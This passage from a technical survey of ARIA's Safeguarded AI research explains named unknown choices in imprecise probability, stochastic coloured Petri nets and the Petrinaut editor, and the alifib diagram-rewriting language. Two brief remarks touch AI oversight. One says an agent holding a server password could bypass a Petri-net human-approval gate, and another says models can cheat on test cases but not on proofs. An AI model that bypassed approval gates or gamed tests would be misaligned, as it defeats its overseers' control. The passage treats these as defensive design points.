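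and an unknown choice would be the same as a fair coin. Earlier theories avoided this result by giving up some of the laws. The convex powerset monad gives up the first equation. Two other established theories give it up as well, and one of them also drops t ⊕ t = t while the other drops t + t = t.

### Naming the unknowns

Liell-Cock and Staton keep the laws by giving every unknown choice a name. Draws with the same name are the same choice, and draws with different names may come out differently. In step 4 the variable changes from x to y, but it still refers to the choice a₁. The derivation can continue without ever producing a second choice a₂, so the chance of "yes" stays at 0.5.

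A program's meaning is now a function. For every way of setting its names, it gives an ordinary probability distribution. With two names, one for each side of the coin, there are four settings:

| a₁, used after heads | a₂, used after tails | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | 0.5 |
| heads | tails | 1 |
| tails | heads | 0 |
| tails | tails | 0.5 |

A program with a single name has only the first and last rows. The attacker makes one choice, or one for each value of the key bit if the attacker can see it. The credal set consists of all weighted averages of the rows.

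The structure behind this is a *graded monad*, in which every program carries a label called a grade, and running programs in sequence combines their grades. Here the grade is the set of names a program uses. Two programs run in sequence must have no names in common, so a program used twice must have its choices renamed the second time. The law t ⊕ u = u ⊕ t holds only in a weaker form, where swapping the options also requires swapping the two values of the name. This blocks the collapse above, whose second step swaps the options in only one of two copies of t ⊕ u that depend on the same name.

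Liell-Cock and Staton prove two main theorems about their construction. First, when programs run in sequence, the resulting range of probabilities is never wider than the one from the convex powerset monad, and is sometimes narrower. Second, treating more programs as equal, for example by removing the names, would either equate programs that have different credal sets or break the laws.

The theory covers only finite sets of outcomes and has no loops, because a loop could make an unlimited number of unknown choices. It also does not cover learning about an unknown from repeated draws.

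### A small language that uses the names

The 2026 paper implements the theory as IMP, a library of about 1,200 lines for the programming language Haskell. IMP represents the coin from the start of this section as an unknown choice between an ordinary 0.3 coin and an ordinary 0.6 coin. Before a program runs, Haskell's type checker rejects it if it uses the same name for two draws that could both happen in one run. ARIA helped fund both papers.

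Liell-Cock and Staton test the library on a robot that must make two moves to reach its goal, each of which succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. Its chance of arriving is between 0.36 and 0.81. Other problems have an exact answer despite the unknowns. In the Monty Hall game, a player picks one of three doors in the hope of finding a car, the host opens another door to reveal a goat, and the player may switch. Nobody knows how the host chooses when both of the other doors hide goats. IMP gives the chance of winning by switching as exactly 2/3, however the host chooses.

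IMP finds exact limits by trying every setting of the names. Twenty names give about a million settings, and in general no known method avoids this kind of growth. Two faster methods approximate the limits. One searches for the worst case by following the slope, but it can miss that case, and on one family of test problems it stayed accurate only up to seven unknowns. The other calculates with whole ranges in a single pass. Its range always contains the true one but can be much wider. In one example the true average score is exactly 0, and this method gives −5 to 5. The wider range can still be good enough for a safety guarantee, because a system that meets its limit under the wider range also meets it under the true one.

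An unknown that stays fixed over time is harder to represent. For example, a coin's chance of heads might be fixed at some unknown value between 0.3 and 0.6. If that value is 0.5, the chance of getting one head and one tail in two tosses is also 0.5. A modeller who uses a single unknown choice between the two extreme coins for both tosses gets a range of 0.42 to 0.48, which excludes the true value. Giving each toss its own named choice produces a range of 0.42 to 0.54, which contains the true value whatever it is, but also allows for a coin that changes between tosses.

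The village pump has the same problem over 8,760 hours. Each hour has its own name, so trying every setting is infeasible. The danger score from the tank example removes the need to try them all because it covers every success rate of 0.9 or more at once.

Liell-Cock and Staton compare IMP with noDice, another recent language, which also has unknown choices but does not name them. They credit noDice with state-of-the-art methods of calculation, but the order of independent steps matters in noDice, unlike in IMP.

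### Complete rules for diagrams

Fabio Zanasi's project at University College London aimed to provide *complete* rules for string diagrams of random processes. Rules are complete if they can turn any diagram into any other that has the same meaning. Software could then check that two models are equivalent by rewriting one into the other a piece at a time, without calculating the full table of probabilities.

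The rules must distinguish copying a random bit from generating a new one. If one fair coin toss feeds both inputs of an AND gate, the output is 1 half the time, but if two separate tosses feed them, it is 1 a quarter of the time. In ordinary logic "x and x" equals x, but for random bits this holds only if both inputs are copies of the same toss. String diagrams show the copying explicitly.

Piedeleu, Torres-Ruiz and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Axiomatisation of Equivalence for Discrete Probabilistic Programming*, gave rules for proving that circuits of random bits are equivalent. They also added a gate for conditioning on an observation, which passes a value on if its two inputs agree and otherwise outputs nothing. Bonchi and Cioffo (2026) note in *Completeness for Probabilistic Boolean Tapes* that, for circuits with this gate, the rules compare probabilities only up to a constant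 factor. A circuit that always outputs 1 therefore counts as equal to one that outputs 1 half the time and otherwise nothing. This does not matter when the only question is what is likely once an output has arrived, but an engineer also needs to know how often an alarm responds at all. Bonchi and Cioffo, partly funded by ARIA, found rules for comparing the exact probabilities. Their diagrams can also show a process branching into alternatives.

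Other rules cover continuous quantities. *Graphical Quadratic Algebra* (2024), which predates ARIA's call, has rules for Gaussian distributions (bell curves). *A Complete Diagrammatic Calculus for Conditional Gaussian Mixtures* (2025), by Torres-Ruiz, Piedeleu and colleagues with funding from ARIA, combines these curves with discrete choices. Its diagrams can describe a level sensor whose errors follow a narrow curve when it works and a wide one when it is faulty. Mixtures of bell curves can approximate any continuous distribution as closely as one likes, so the range of possible models is large. But the calculus only allows an on-or-off output to depend on on-or-off inputs, which excludes the thermostat, because it turns a continuous temperature into a heater setting.

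Sarkis and Zanasi (2025), in *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning*, combine this line of work with Liell-Cock and Staton's. They draw unknown bits as an extra set of wires that enter a box from below, and obtain complete rules for circuits that contain both coins and unknown bits. They can also add the conditioning gate, so that one calculus contains chance, unknown choices and processes that may produce no result, the three kinds of uncertainty in ARIA's call. However, the calculus works only for systems made of bits, and it presumably has the same trouble with constant factors as the 2024 calculus, which supplies its rules for conditioning.

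Sarkis and Zanasi also give up some of what the names provided, and they accept that their language is less expressive than Liell-Cock and Staton's. Every unknown bit in their language is new, so a program can use one twice only by drawing it once and storing the result. The third law fails because moving a step out of two branches changes the number of unknown bits in the program.

Pawel Sobocinski's project in Tallinn starts from similar diagrams, but its goal is to state requirements. His team plans to combine the diagrams with first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists", so that a diagram can express both a random system and claims about it.

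### Random functions

Ohad Kammar's project at Edinburgh dealt with a gap in the usual mathematics of probability. A water company might want to treat its demand throughout tomorrow as a single random function of time. Many programming languages are *higher-order*, meaning that a program can receive and return functions like any other value. A probabilistic language of this kind should also let programs choose functions at random.

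Standard probability theory starts with a list of the events that have probabilities. In 1961 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that, for functions on the real line, no such list lets the theory handle the basic operation of applying a function to a number.

*Quasi-Borel spaces*, which Kammar, Staton and two colleagues introduced in 2017, start instead with a list of permitted ways to turn a random real number into a random object. The list has to meet three conditions:

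- It includes the methods that ignore the number and always return the same object.
- Transforming the number first, by any function that standard probability theory accepts, gives another permitted method.
- One may cut the number line into a sequence of pieces of the kind the standard theory accepts, and use a different permitted method on each.

Roughly, a method for producing random functions is permitted if applying those functions to permitted random inputs always gives permitted random outputs. Functions then have a space of their own, and a program can choose a function at random as it would a number.

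Kammar planned to build a calculus on quasi-Borel spaces for describing random processes, with a syntax that software could check and keep versions of. According to ARIA, he offered to let the other teams place their formalisms inside his calculus, or to place his inside theirs. The example given was imprecise probability. Liell-Cock and Staton's theory also describes randomness by how a program produces its results, so they thought quasi-Borel spaces might extend it to functions, but they left this for later.

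### Learning with partial hypotheses

All the work so far takes the range from 0.3 to 0.6 as given. Vanessa Kosoy's project studied how to learn from hypotheses that each describe only part of the world. In ordinary Bayesian learning, each hypothesis must assign a probability to everything the learner might see. The world is usually more complicated than any of the hypotheses, and when it is, many of the standard guarantees no longer apply.

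Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who was also on the ARIA team, had developed an alternative called infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis can leave some probabilities unspecified. For example, a hypothesis might specify that the pump succeeds at least nine times in ten on cold days, but specify nothing about hot days. The learner judges each action by the worst case the hypothesis allows. If it must choose between a bet on the 0.3-to-0.6 coin and a bet with the same stakes that wins with probability exactly 0.4, it takes the second, because the coin's probability of winning could be as low as 0.3.

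*Regret* is how much worse a learner does than one that knew the right hypothesis from the start. If the coin lands heads at least half the time, the learner should eventually discover this and switch bets, and a regret bound limits what it loses in the meantime. Part of Kosoy's project was to prove such bounds. ARIA's call left open how wide a class of models to guard against, and the bounds could help with this because a learner with good bounds could narrow the class as evidence came in. A modeller would still have to supply the initial hypotheses.

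### Connecting them to the main framework

Sarkis and Zanasi's calculus shows that two of these lines of work can be combined. The teams also overlap, since Owen Lynch belongs to both Staton's team and Myers's. But the published accounts of DOTS contain no doctrine for credal sets, and the papers on imprecise probability use other foundations.

The convex powerset monad cannot be added directly to DOTS as another kind of system, because machines in DOTS update simultaneously and the monad's result depends on which machine goes first. Named choices remove this obstacle, but a doctrine based on them would have to track the names in every system.

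Double categories are also difficult to draw when processes are placed side by side. The existing diagrams already use both dimensions of the page for the two kinds of arrow, so this would need a third dimension, and Sarkis and Zanasi decided against using them. DOTS relies on double categories in which systems are placed side by side, and Sarkis and Zanasi knew of no general way to draw those.

Names would also have to work across organisations. Suppose two water companies each build a model with an unknown operator who may open a valve. When somebody joins the models, the language has to record whether they share one operator or have two. If a coin toss decides which company's valve matters that day, one operator who cannot see the toss might be unable to change the chance of a flood, while two who act separately could make a flood certain.

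## Stochastic dynamic coloured Petri nets and the Petrinaut editor

While the theorists looked for a framework that could hold every kind of model, other people in the programme chose one kind and started building. A *stochastic dynamic coloured Petri net* (SDCPN) is a Petri net whose tokens carry data that can change continuously and randomly. ARIA (2026) argued for these nets in September in *SDCPNs: A Common Language for Complex Systems*, a post in the programme's online notebook. HASH, a software company that makes an editor for such nets, evidently helped write the post, because its closing pages describe HASH's tools in the first person.

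### From tokens to random change

An ordinary Petri net has *places*, drawn as circles, and *transitions*, drawn as rectangles. Tokens sit in the places, and arrows run between places and transitions. A transition can fire when every place with an arrow into it holds enough tokens. Firing removes those tokens and puts new ones wherever the outgoing arrows lead. If m counts the tokens in each place, s(t) counts what transition t takes and r(t) counts what it returns, then t can fire when s(t) ≤ m, and afterwards the count is

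m′ = m − s(t) + r(t)

Suppose the village now has two pumps and one technician. The net has four places: "running", "broken", "in repair" and "technician free". The transition "break" moves a token from "running" to "broken". "Start repair" takes a token from "broken" and one from "technician free", and puts one in "in repair". "Finish repair" takes that token and puts one in "running" and one in "technician free". If both pumps break, the second has to wait for repair until the technician's token returns, so the net needs no separate rule for queues.

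This net shows what can happen, but not when or how often, and it does not distinguish between the two pumps. An SDCPN adds four features.

The first is *colour*, which means data attached to a token. A pump's token might carry its wear x, from 0 for new to 1 for worn out. A *guard* is a condition on that data. For a transition called "service" it could be

G(x) = 1 if x ≥ 0.8, and 0 otherwise

so that the technician services only worn pumps.

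The second is *random firing times*. A transition that could fire draws a random delay, and fires at the end of it if it still can. In the commonest case it has a rate λ, which may depend on the token's data, and

P(fires within the next short time dt) ≈ λ(x) dt

Say one pump is running and the other is in repair. The running pump breaks at a rate of 0.1 per hour, and the technician finishes at a rate of 0.3 per hour. The chance that neither has happened after t hours is

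e^(−0.1t) × e^(−0.3t) = e^(−0.4t)

The two clocks together act like one clock with a rate of 0.4 per hour, so the average wait is 1/0.4 = 2.5 hours. The breakdown comes first with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25, so a quarter of the time the village loses its second pump before it gets the first one back.

*Modular Stochastic Rewritable Petri Nets* (2025) describes how adding up rates in this way for every state turns the whole net into a continuous-time Markov chain. If repairs start as soon as the technician is free, the times the village spends with two, one and no pumps running are in the ratio 9 : 6 : 2, so it has no water from either pump about 12% of the time. A second technician would cut this to about 6%.

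These delays are convenient but often unrealistic. With them, a repair that averages 3 hours 20 minutes would finish within ten minutes about one time in 20. Later versions of ARIA's models draw a more realistic duration, store it on the token and count it down to zero.

Counting down needs the third feature, *continuous change*. While a token sits in a place, its data can follow a differential equation

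dx = f(x, p) dt

where p stands for fixed constants. Let the wear of a better pump rise by 0.01 per hour, so that its service falls due after 80 hours, and let its breakdown rate be 0.01x. The chance that it survives until the service is

exp(−∫₀⁸⁰ 0.01 × 0.01t dt) = e^(−0.32) ≈ 0.73

and it breaks down first 27% of the time. Servicing it at a wear of 0.4 reduces this to about 8%, at the price of twice as many services.

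The fourth feature, *random fluctuation*, adds noise:

dx = f(x, p) dt + σ(x, p) dB

Here B is Brownian motion, the standard mathematical model of continuous jitter, and σ sets its size. If σ is 0.02, the wear after 64 hours averages 0.64 with a standard deviation of 0.16. About one unserviced pump in six would then be past 0.8, well ahead of schedule. Noise like this can also make the wear go down, which doesn't happen in a real pump, so it is better suited to modelling things like the weather.

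### From air traffic to hybrid systems

Mariken Everdij and Henk Blom developed SDCPNs in the early 2000s at the National Aerospace Laboratory in the Netherlands to estimate the probability of a mid-air collision. Collisions are too rare to observe in tests, and they depend on interactions among many aircraft, pilots, controllers and instruments.

The definition has 12 elements, which cover the net, the starting tokens and the four features. It also gives rules for ties. A transition that needs no delay fires before any other. If two transitions become ready at the same instant and each would disable the other, both are equally likely to fire. The programme's language would need similar rules for cases such as a tank reaching its overflow level just as a signal opens the drain.

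Everdij and Blom relate the nets to *general stochastic hybrid systems* in a book chapter. Such a system has a current mode, follows a stochastic differential equation within that mode, and jumps to another mode at random or on reaching a boundary. Everdij and Blom prove that one can translate an SDCPN into a hybrid system with the same probabilities, provided that the number of tokens stays finite and no delay-free transition is ready to fire at the start. One can also translate a hybrid system with finitely many modes into an SDCPN, under a mild condition on its equations.

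The translation is useful because nets are easier to write, while more theorems are available for hybrid systems. One of their examples is an aircraft whose engine and navigation system can each fail and recover. The aircraft is a token carrying six numbers for its position and velocity in three dimensions. The net has seven places, and the hybrid system has eight modes, one for each combination of whether the engine works, whether the navigation works, and whether the aircraft has landed. Each extra piece of equipment adds two places to the net but doubles the number of modes, so with ten pieces the net would have 23 places and the hybrid system 2,048 modes.

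### Eight trucks and two service bays

The truck fleet model in ARIA's post uses all four features. A haulage firm with eight trucks has to decide when to service each one. Loads appear at random on a freight board, each requiring 420 km of flat motorway, 180 km of stop-start city driving or 260 km of mountain road. A load that no truck collects within ten hours goes to a competitor. The firm has 2.2 times the normal driving time to deliver, and loses 30% of the revenue if it is late. If the truck breaks down on the way, the firm loses the load and pays for the recovery.

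Each truck is one token with 19 data fields. Some track the wear on its brakes, engine and tyres, which follows differential equations. Brakes wear 2.5 times faster on mountain descents, engines wear faster under load, and tyre wear depends on the road surface and the weather. Two other fields fluctuate at random during a trip. One describes how hard the road is on the truck and multiplies all wear and fuel use, and the other changes the truck's speed.

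The depot has two bays, two technicians and a stock of parts. A truck that reaches a wear threshold gets a five-hour service and leaves as good as new. A truck that breaks down needs a tow and a 12-hour repair, which restores it only partly. During the repair, other trucks may miss their services and become more likely to break down. The firm would overlook this effect if it planned for each truck separately.

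The model's use of the most worn component alone to set the breakdown rate is open to question, because it means a truck with three badly worn parts fails no more often than a truck with one. If the parts failed independently, their rates would add up, as in the race between the two clocks, and the truck with three worn parts would fail three times as often.

The model also limits driving hours. A guard stops the depot from sending out a truck that has passed the limit, and the driver must then rest there for 11 hours. The EU regulation that ARIA cites normally limits driving to nine hours a day and requires a 45-minute break after four and a half hours. ARIA describes the nine hours as a limit on continuous driving and does not mention the break. The mistake matters little in a demonstration, but only somebody who knows the law would catch it.

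ARIA lists its main simplifications as a single depot, identical trucks and interchangeable parts. A real firm has several depots, trucks of different ages, separate spares for each component and seasonal demand.

In the gas supply model, a company delivers liquid nitrogen and oxygen to customers' tanks, which must neither run dry nor overfill. In the chip factory model, batches of wafers go through 28 steps on 16 shared machines. The machines wear out and collect dust, so the manager has to balance output against defects.

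In the factory model, nobody can split a batch to rework only the spoiled wafers. ARIA says that splitting batches would make contamination less costly, so the model makes frequent maintenance look better than it would be in a real factory. Comparisons between scenarios are therefore skewed, although ARIA argues that they remain valid because every scenario has the same simplification.

### What one can prove when the states are finite

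The two-pump net has only five possible states. Three of them have a free technician and no, one or two broken pumps. In the other two, one pump is in repair and the other is either running or broken. A program can find all five by starting from the first state, firing every transition that can fire, and recording each new state until no more appear. It can then answer four kinds of question:

| Property | Question | Answer for the pumps |
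|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Can the net reach exactly this state? | One pump can be broken while the other is in repair |
| Coverability | Can it reach a state with at least these tokens? | Some state has at least one broken pump and a free technician |
| Boundedness | How many tokens can a place hold at most? | "In repair" never holds more than one |
| Liveness | Can every transition fire at least once? | All three can |

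These answers are proofs. The search ignores time, so a state that it does not find is impossible however long each step takes.

The simplest version of the gas model, with no times or data, shows what such a search can find. The customer's nitrogen tank holds up to 54 units and starts at 42. The supplier orders 12 more when the level falls to 15, with at most two loads on order at once. The level can never rise above 42, and the relief valve never opens. In a second version, the supplier reorders whenever the customer has drawn eight units, without accounting for the liquid nitrogen that boils away. If enough boils off, the tank empties before the customer has drawn eight units, so no order goes out, the production line stops, and nothing in the net can restart it.

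ARIA's test for liveness is weaker than the usual textbook definition. A net in which each transition fires once and everything then stops would pass it. The textbook definition requires that every transition can still fire later, whatever has happened so far, and the second gas model doesn't meet that requirement.

Even a finite search can take too long. There are 495 ways to spread eight identical trucks over five places, but 390,625 if colour is used to tell the trucks apart. If tokens can accumulate without limit, an algorithm can still decide reachability, but its running time can grow faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

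### Why real numbers stop the search

Wear varies continuously in the truck model, so 0.4 and 0.4001 are different states and an exhaustive search would never end. Rounding makes the number of states finite but still too large to search. If each truck has three kinds of wear, each rounded to 100 steps, and five possible places, eight trucks have about 4 × 10^53 states. Someone would also have to bound the rounding errors. Computer scientists proved in the 1990s that no algorithm can decide reachability for hybrid systems in general, even without randomness.

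Some proofs still carry over from plain nets. Removing the data from every token and ignoring the guards and delays leaves a plain net that is a sound abstraction of the full model, so if no more than two trucks can occupy the bays in the plain net, the same is true in the full one. But whether a truck's brakes are likely to fail on a mountain depends on the data that the plain net leaves out. ARIA calls formal guarantees for these models an open research problem and gives this as one reason for investing in them. One approach is to find certificates, like the village tank's danger score, that cover whole ranges of states at once.

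For now, the post offers sampling, which means running the model many times and counting the failures. If 300,000 simulated years pass without a dry tank, the yearly chance is below one in 100,000 with 95% confidence. Supporting a limit of one in a billion the same way would take three billion simulated years.

Two methods need far fewer runs. *Importance sampling* makes failures artificially common and corrects for it afterwards. Suppose disaster requires two independent faults, each with a chance of one in 1,000. If the simulation raises each chance to one half, about a quarter of the runs end in disaster. Counting each of those as (0.001/0.5)² = 0.000004 of a disaster gives an average over all runs of about one in a million, which is the true probability.

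An *interacting particle system* splits the path to a disaster into stages, such as two aircraft coming within 20 km, then 10 km, then 5 km of each other. It runs many copies of the model, drops those that fail to reach the next stage, and duplicates the others. If one copy in ten gets through each of nine stages, the chance of disaster is 10^−9, and 1,000 copies per stage take only 9,000 partial runs. The method can restart a copy from the stage it has reached because of the *strong Markov property*, which means that the copy's future depends only on its state at that point.

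Both methods give estimates, not proofs. If a modeller using importance sampling raises the chance of the wrong faults, the runs miss the most likely route to disaster, and the estimate can look precise while being far too low.

Another problem is that a simulation needs a number for every rate. In a plain Petri net, any transition that can fire may fire, so a modeller can easily include an event of unknown probability. This is no longer possible once every transition has a rate. For example, the rate at which an intruder switches off a pump is unknown. A modeller can try several values, but a real intruder might wait until the other pump breaks.

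### Master's team

Jade Master, whose first project for ARIA has closed, now leads a team that works on SDCPNs. ARIA has given the team £279,000, according to the Manifund fundraising page *Developing correct-by-construction world models for verification of frontier AI*. The team is asking for more money on that page because ARIA pays in arrears and the team wants to continue after its contract ends.

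The team's foundations start with *Colored Petri Nets are Monoidal Double Functors* (Master and Moeller, 2025), which separates a coloured net into a plain net and an interpretation. The plain net generates a category whose objects are token counts and whose arrows are sequences of firings. The interpretation gives each place its set of colours and each transition a list of the ways it can fire. In the paper's example, a vending machine has one transition, "buy", with seven ways of firing, one of which takes in a 50-cent coin and returns a candy bar and 25 cents.

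Engineers have long *unfolded* coloured nets to use tools made for plain ones. They make a separate place for every colour and a separate transition for every way of firing, so the vending machine becomes a plain net with six places and seven transitions. Master and Moeller prove that the firing sequences of a coloured net correspond exactly to those of its unfolding. The difficulty with real numbers remains, because a place whose tokens carry a real number unfolds into infinitely many places.

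Their paper leaves out random delays and continuous change, and they call it a first step towards a full account of SDCPNs. They conjecture that coloured nets with open ends would form a systems theory in DOTS, the framework in which Myers has announced his doctrine of flavoured nets.

On the fundraising page, Master reports that the team has since developed the foundations of SDCPNs further and has a first method for checking whether a model meets a requirement. The method uses "Monte Carlo optimization" and runs in HASH's editor. The team next plans a temporal logic, a language for claims about what happens over time, to be used for adjusting models to meet a safety specification. It also wants theorems for breaking large models into parts, and a way to build a net automatically from the behaviour it should have. Master expects there will still be work to do on checking when the programme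 ends in November 2027, and is looking for other funders.

### HASH and its editor

ARIA has put HASH in charge of Interaction Paradigms, the part of the programme that designs how people read and correct models. HASH also builds its own models. Its *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains* (2025) announced a project on chemical and pharmaceutical supply chains with Nobuko Yoshida and David Parker at Oxford. Parker co-created PRISM, a program that computes the probability that a Markov process goes wrong.

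The company's editor, Petrinaut, is free and open-source and runs in a web browser. Users can draw a net, watch the tokens move, and run many simulations with different settings. HASH's *Text-to-simulation* (2026) describes an AI assistant for people who know a warehouse or a disease but have never seen a Petri net. The assistant asks about the main states and events, what the user wants to measure, and which scenarios to try. It then builds the net and writes the code for its rates and equations. The editor reports any code that does not compile, and the assistant corrects it. HASH says this takes minutes instead of days.

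The corrections fix faulty code, not false assumptions about the warehouse. When the user is unsure, the assistant makes guesses for somebody to check later. The truck model's driving hours show how easily working code can contain a wrong fact. When an assistant can produce models in minutes, most of the remaining work is auditing them.

Part of a Petrinaut model is in the drawing and the rest is in code. According to SkillsMP's *petrinaut*, an instruction file for AI agents, the editor stores a transition's guard or rate as a JavaScript function, along with another for the rule that determines the tokens it produces. ARIA argues that SDCPNs make randomness easier to inspect than ordinary simulators do, because each distribution belongs to a specific part of the model. This is an advantage, but a reader still has to understand the function, which can be as complicated as its author likes.

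HASH also uses Petri nets to organise AI agents. Ma (2026), in *Petri Net-Powered Agents*, gives the example of requiring a person's approval before software goes live. The transition "deploy" can be made to require a token that only "approve" produces, so no sequence of firings deploys without approval. Such nets can have few states and no real numbers, in which case every check in the table applies in full. The guarantee covers only what agents do through the net, so an agent that has the server password could bypass it.

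### Whether these nets suit "virtually any" domain

ARIA concludes that SDCPNs suit "virtually any cyber-physical domain", meaning one in which computers monitor or control a physical process. On its *Simulations* product page, HASH promises that users can still prove things about simulations as they grow more realistic. This is too strong, because the proofs HASH lists are the ones ARIA says do not apply directly once tokens carry real numbers.

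The claim about representation is easier to defend, though it has limits. A token carries a finite list of numbers, so a net can represent the temperature along a metal rod only if the modeller divides the rod into segments. In Everdij and Blom's definition, a token's data changes at a rate that depends on that token alone. Two tanks that continuously exchange water through a pipe therefore have to share a token. A power grid in which every generator affects the others might become one enormous token, and the net would then lose much of its structure. Petrinaut is more flexible, since an equation in SkillsMP's file receives all the tokens in a place. Anyone who wants to apply Everdij and Blom's theorems to a Petrinaut model would first have to check that the model fits their definition.

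Petrinaut accepts arbitrary code in its transitions, so it could represent nearly any process, as any programming language could. For the programme, what can then be proved about the process matters more. ARIA's three examples are all about running an industrial business well, and none includes a neural network controller, a formal safety specification or a certificate. ARIA describes the neural controller as the only difference between air traffic safety and the programme's own problem. That difference is large, because a network with 10^8 parameters would be a single function inside one transition, and the Petri net's structure would reveal nothing about what the network does.

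SDCPNs seem to be one language within the shared one, despite the title of ARIA's post. They cannot express a safety requirement, contain a proof or leave a probability unknown, all of which ARIA wanted from its language in 2024. Ammann had also warned against settling on any one existing formalism. But SDCPNs have a precise definition, an editor and worked examples, whereas nobody outside the programme can yet read the shared language's reference definition. An engineer can build a world model in Petrinaut today, but moving it into the shared language later would need a translation, and so far Master and Moeller have only conjectured one for the simpler nets without time.

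## alifib, a language whose programs are diagrams

When Petrinaut simulates a fleet of trucks, its user has to trust that the editor and the code behind it followed the net's rules. Amar Hadzihasanovic, a researcher at Tallinn University of Technology, leads development of alifib, a language in which the run itself is an object that a small program can check. He described it in August 2026 in the programme's online notebook, which the research lab Ink & Switch hosts. Alifib is an experimental programming language and a proof assistant that anyone can try in a web browser.

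### Trees, diagrams and cells

Most languages represent a program as a tree. In 57 × (12 + 30), the multiplication is the root, with 57 on one branch and the addition on the other. The rule that turns 12 + 30 into 42 is outside the tree, in the interpreter or compiler, which the user has to trust.

Trees also let a program use a variable twice or not at all, as if any value could be copied or discarded. Hadzihasanovic objects that much of computing doesn't work this way, since nobody can unsend a message. Likewise, the village's technician cannot repair two pumps at once. In a string diagram, each wire carries its value only once, and copying takes a separate box. A tree is the special case in which every wire has boxes for copying and discarding.

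Alifib extends string diagrams to any number of dimensions. Its building blocks are *cells*. A 0-dimensional cell is a point, and a 1-dimensional cell is an arrow from one point to another. A 2-dimensional cell is a surface between two paths of arrows with the same start and end, and a 3-dimensional cell is a solid between two such surfaces. Every cell above dimension 0 has an input side and an output side, so it can be read as an instruction to replace the input with the output. *Higher-dimensional rewriting* is the study of computing with such replacements.

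### Two letters and one rule

Hadzihasanovic's first example has four cells:

| Cell | Dimension | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| pt | 0 | | |
| a | 1 | pt | pt |
| b | 1 | pt | pt |
| swap | 2 | a b | b a |

Both arrows start and end at the same point, so they can follow each other in any order. The word "a b a b" is a path of four arrows, and so a one-dimensional diagram. Swap is a surface with the path "a b" on one side and "b a" on the other. alifib lists it as another cell beside the letters it acts on, whereas most languages would treat it as a rule of evaluation and keep it apart from the data.

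For the word "a b a b", alifib lists two places where swap fits, the first pair of letters and the second. The user clicks on one, then chooses again from a new list:

a b a b → b a a b → b a b a → b b a a

After three steps no "a b" remains and the run stops. At each step, alifib glues a swap cell onto the edge of the diagram and keeps everything that came before, whereas a text editor would overwrite the word. The result is a two-dimensional diagram with "a b a b" along one edge, "b b a a" along the other and three swaps in between, joined by wires that trace how each letter moved. The user can name this diagram and use it inside larger ones.

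If the user starts with the second pair, the word passes through "a b b a" instead of "b a a b". A log would show two different histories, but gluing the first two swaps on in either order produces the same diagram because they affect separate letters. The only constraint on order in the diagram is that the third swap needs the results of the other two.

The word has dimension 1 and its run has dimension 2. In general, a computation on n-dimensional data is itself (n+1)-dimensional data, which is the founding principle of the field. Another program can therefore work on a run.

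Suppose somebody adds a two-dimensional cell called "jump", which takes "a a b" to "b a a" in one step. They can then add a three-dimensional cell with two swaps as its input and one jump as its output. The last two swaps in the run above do what a jump does, so the new cell applies and shortens the run from three steps to two. A three-dimensional diagram records this change, with the old run on one side and the new run on the other. In an ordinary language, a program is text and a run is a sequence of machine states, so a tool for shortening runs would need a separate format for them.

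### Finding one diagram inside another

Everything in alifib depends on *subdiagram search*, which finds the places where a rule's input occurs in a larger diagram. Hadzihasanovic and his colleague Diana Kessler released an earlier tool, rewalt, in 2022, but wrote that year in *Data Structures for Topologically Sound Higher-Dimensional Diagram Rewriting* that they had not yet studied the search problem. They needed to solve that problem before software could help much with rewriting.

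Finding a pattern inside a diagram is easier than finding a copy of a small network inside a large one, which is a standard example of a problem with no known fast method. The method in *Higher-Dimensional Subdiagram Matching* (Hadzihasanovic and Kessler, 2023) starts by matching one cell of the pattern with one cell of the diagram. Neighbouring cells share a face, and a face inside a diagram has exactly one cell on each side, so there is only one candidate for each next cell. The program therefore needs only one attempt for each cell in the diagram.

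In three dimensions, a pattern can fit inside a diagram without being a legal match. Hadzihasanovic and Kessler prove that this cannot happen in one or two dimensions. Suppose the pattern is two boxes joined by a wire, and the diagram also contains a third box that takes an output of the first and feeds the second. A single box replacing the matched pair would have to run both before and after the third box. In three dimensions, a quick test for paths that leave the pattern and return to it is enough to rule out illegal matches. With a fixed set of rules, the time for each step grows at worst roughly with the square of the diagram's size.

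That test fails from dimension 4 onwards, where one replacement can create a detour in an untouched part of the diagram. The method in the paper may then have to try every order in which the cells could have been glued together. Ten cells can have up to 3.6 million orders, and 20 cells can have more than two billion billion. In 2023 Hadzihasanovic and Kessler left open whether a fast method exists, but leaned towards thinking not. They did prove that a match can be confirmed quickly given the right order. An AI agent that found a match could therefore supply the order too, so the checker would not have to search.

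Hadzihasanovic and Kessler expected three dimensions to cover most current uses, so few users would need to search in dimension 4 soon. Rewriting words requires a search in dimension 1, and evaluating arithmetic expressions requires one in dimension 2. A program that shortened those evaluations would search in dimension 3.

Size is likely to be a problem sooner, because alifib keeps every step. Moving all the b's to the front of a word made of "a b" repeated n times takes n(n+1)/2 swaps, so a 200-letter word produces a diagram with 5,050 swaps.

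### Computational transparency

A proof assistant such as Lean can confirm that 57 × (12 + 30) = 2394 by working out both sides inside its checker, so the stored proof need not contain any of the arithmetic. A reader who wants to see the calculation has to run it again, and accepting the result means trusting the part of the checker that calculates.

In alifib's version of this example, the program reads the expression as text, works out its structure and evaluates it in binary. The result is a diagram of the whole computation, with 2394 as its output edge. The diagram includes the reading of the text as well as the arithmetic, because both are runs of the same kind. Hadzihasanovic calls this *computational transparency*. In most proof assistants a correctly formed expression is a verified program, while in alifib a correctly formed diagram one dimension up is a verified execution.

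Lean users can get something similar by defining a machine's steps and storing a list of them as a proof. With alifib, they would not have to define what a run is for each new machine.

The trusted part is a *kernel*, a program that checks whether each step is legal. Hadzihasanovic says it is small enough for a person to read. The same kernel checks every step, whether a person clicks through the steps or an AI model proposes them, so whoever chooses the steps does not need to be trusted. AI agents connect through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI models to call outside software.

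The gatekeeper divides the work in the same way, between an untrusted inventor and a trusted checker. ARIA (2025) expects trusted kernels to be useful in training AI models too, because a model can cheat on a set of test cases but a proof has to cover every case. Hadzihasanovic reports no trials with agents so far. A full paper on the language is under review.

### Two boxes that change places

Alifib can also prove general facts, including the *Eckmann–Hilton argument*, a classic proof that certain processes can happen in either order. In its simplest form, a and b are boxes with no wires going in or out. Placing "do nothing" (id) beside such a box changes nothing, and boxes that sit side by side can slide past each other, so

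a∘b = (a ⊗ id)∘(id ⊗ b) = (id ⊗ b)∘(a ⊗ id) = b∘a

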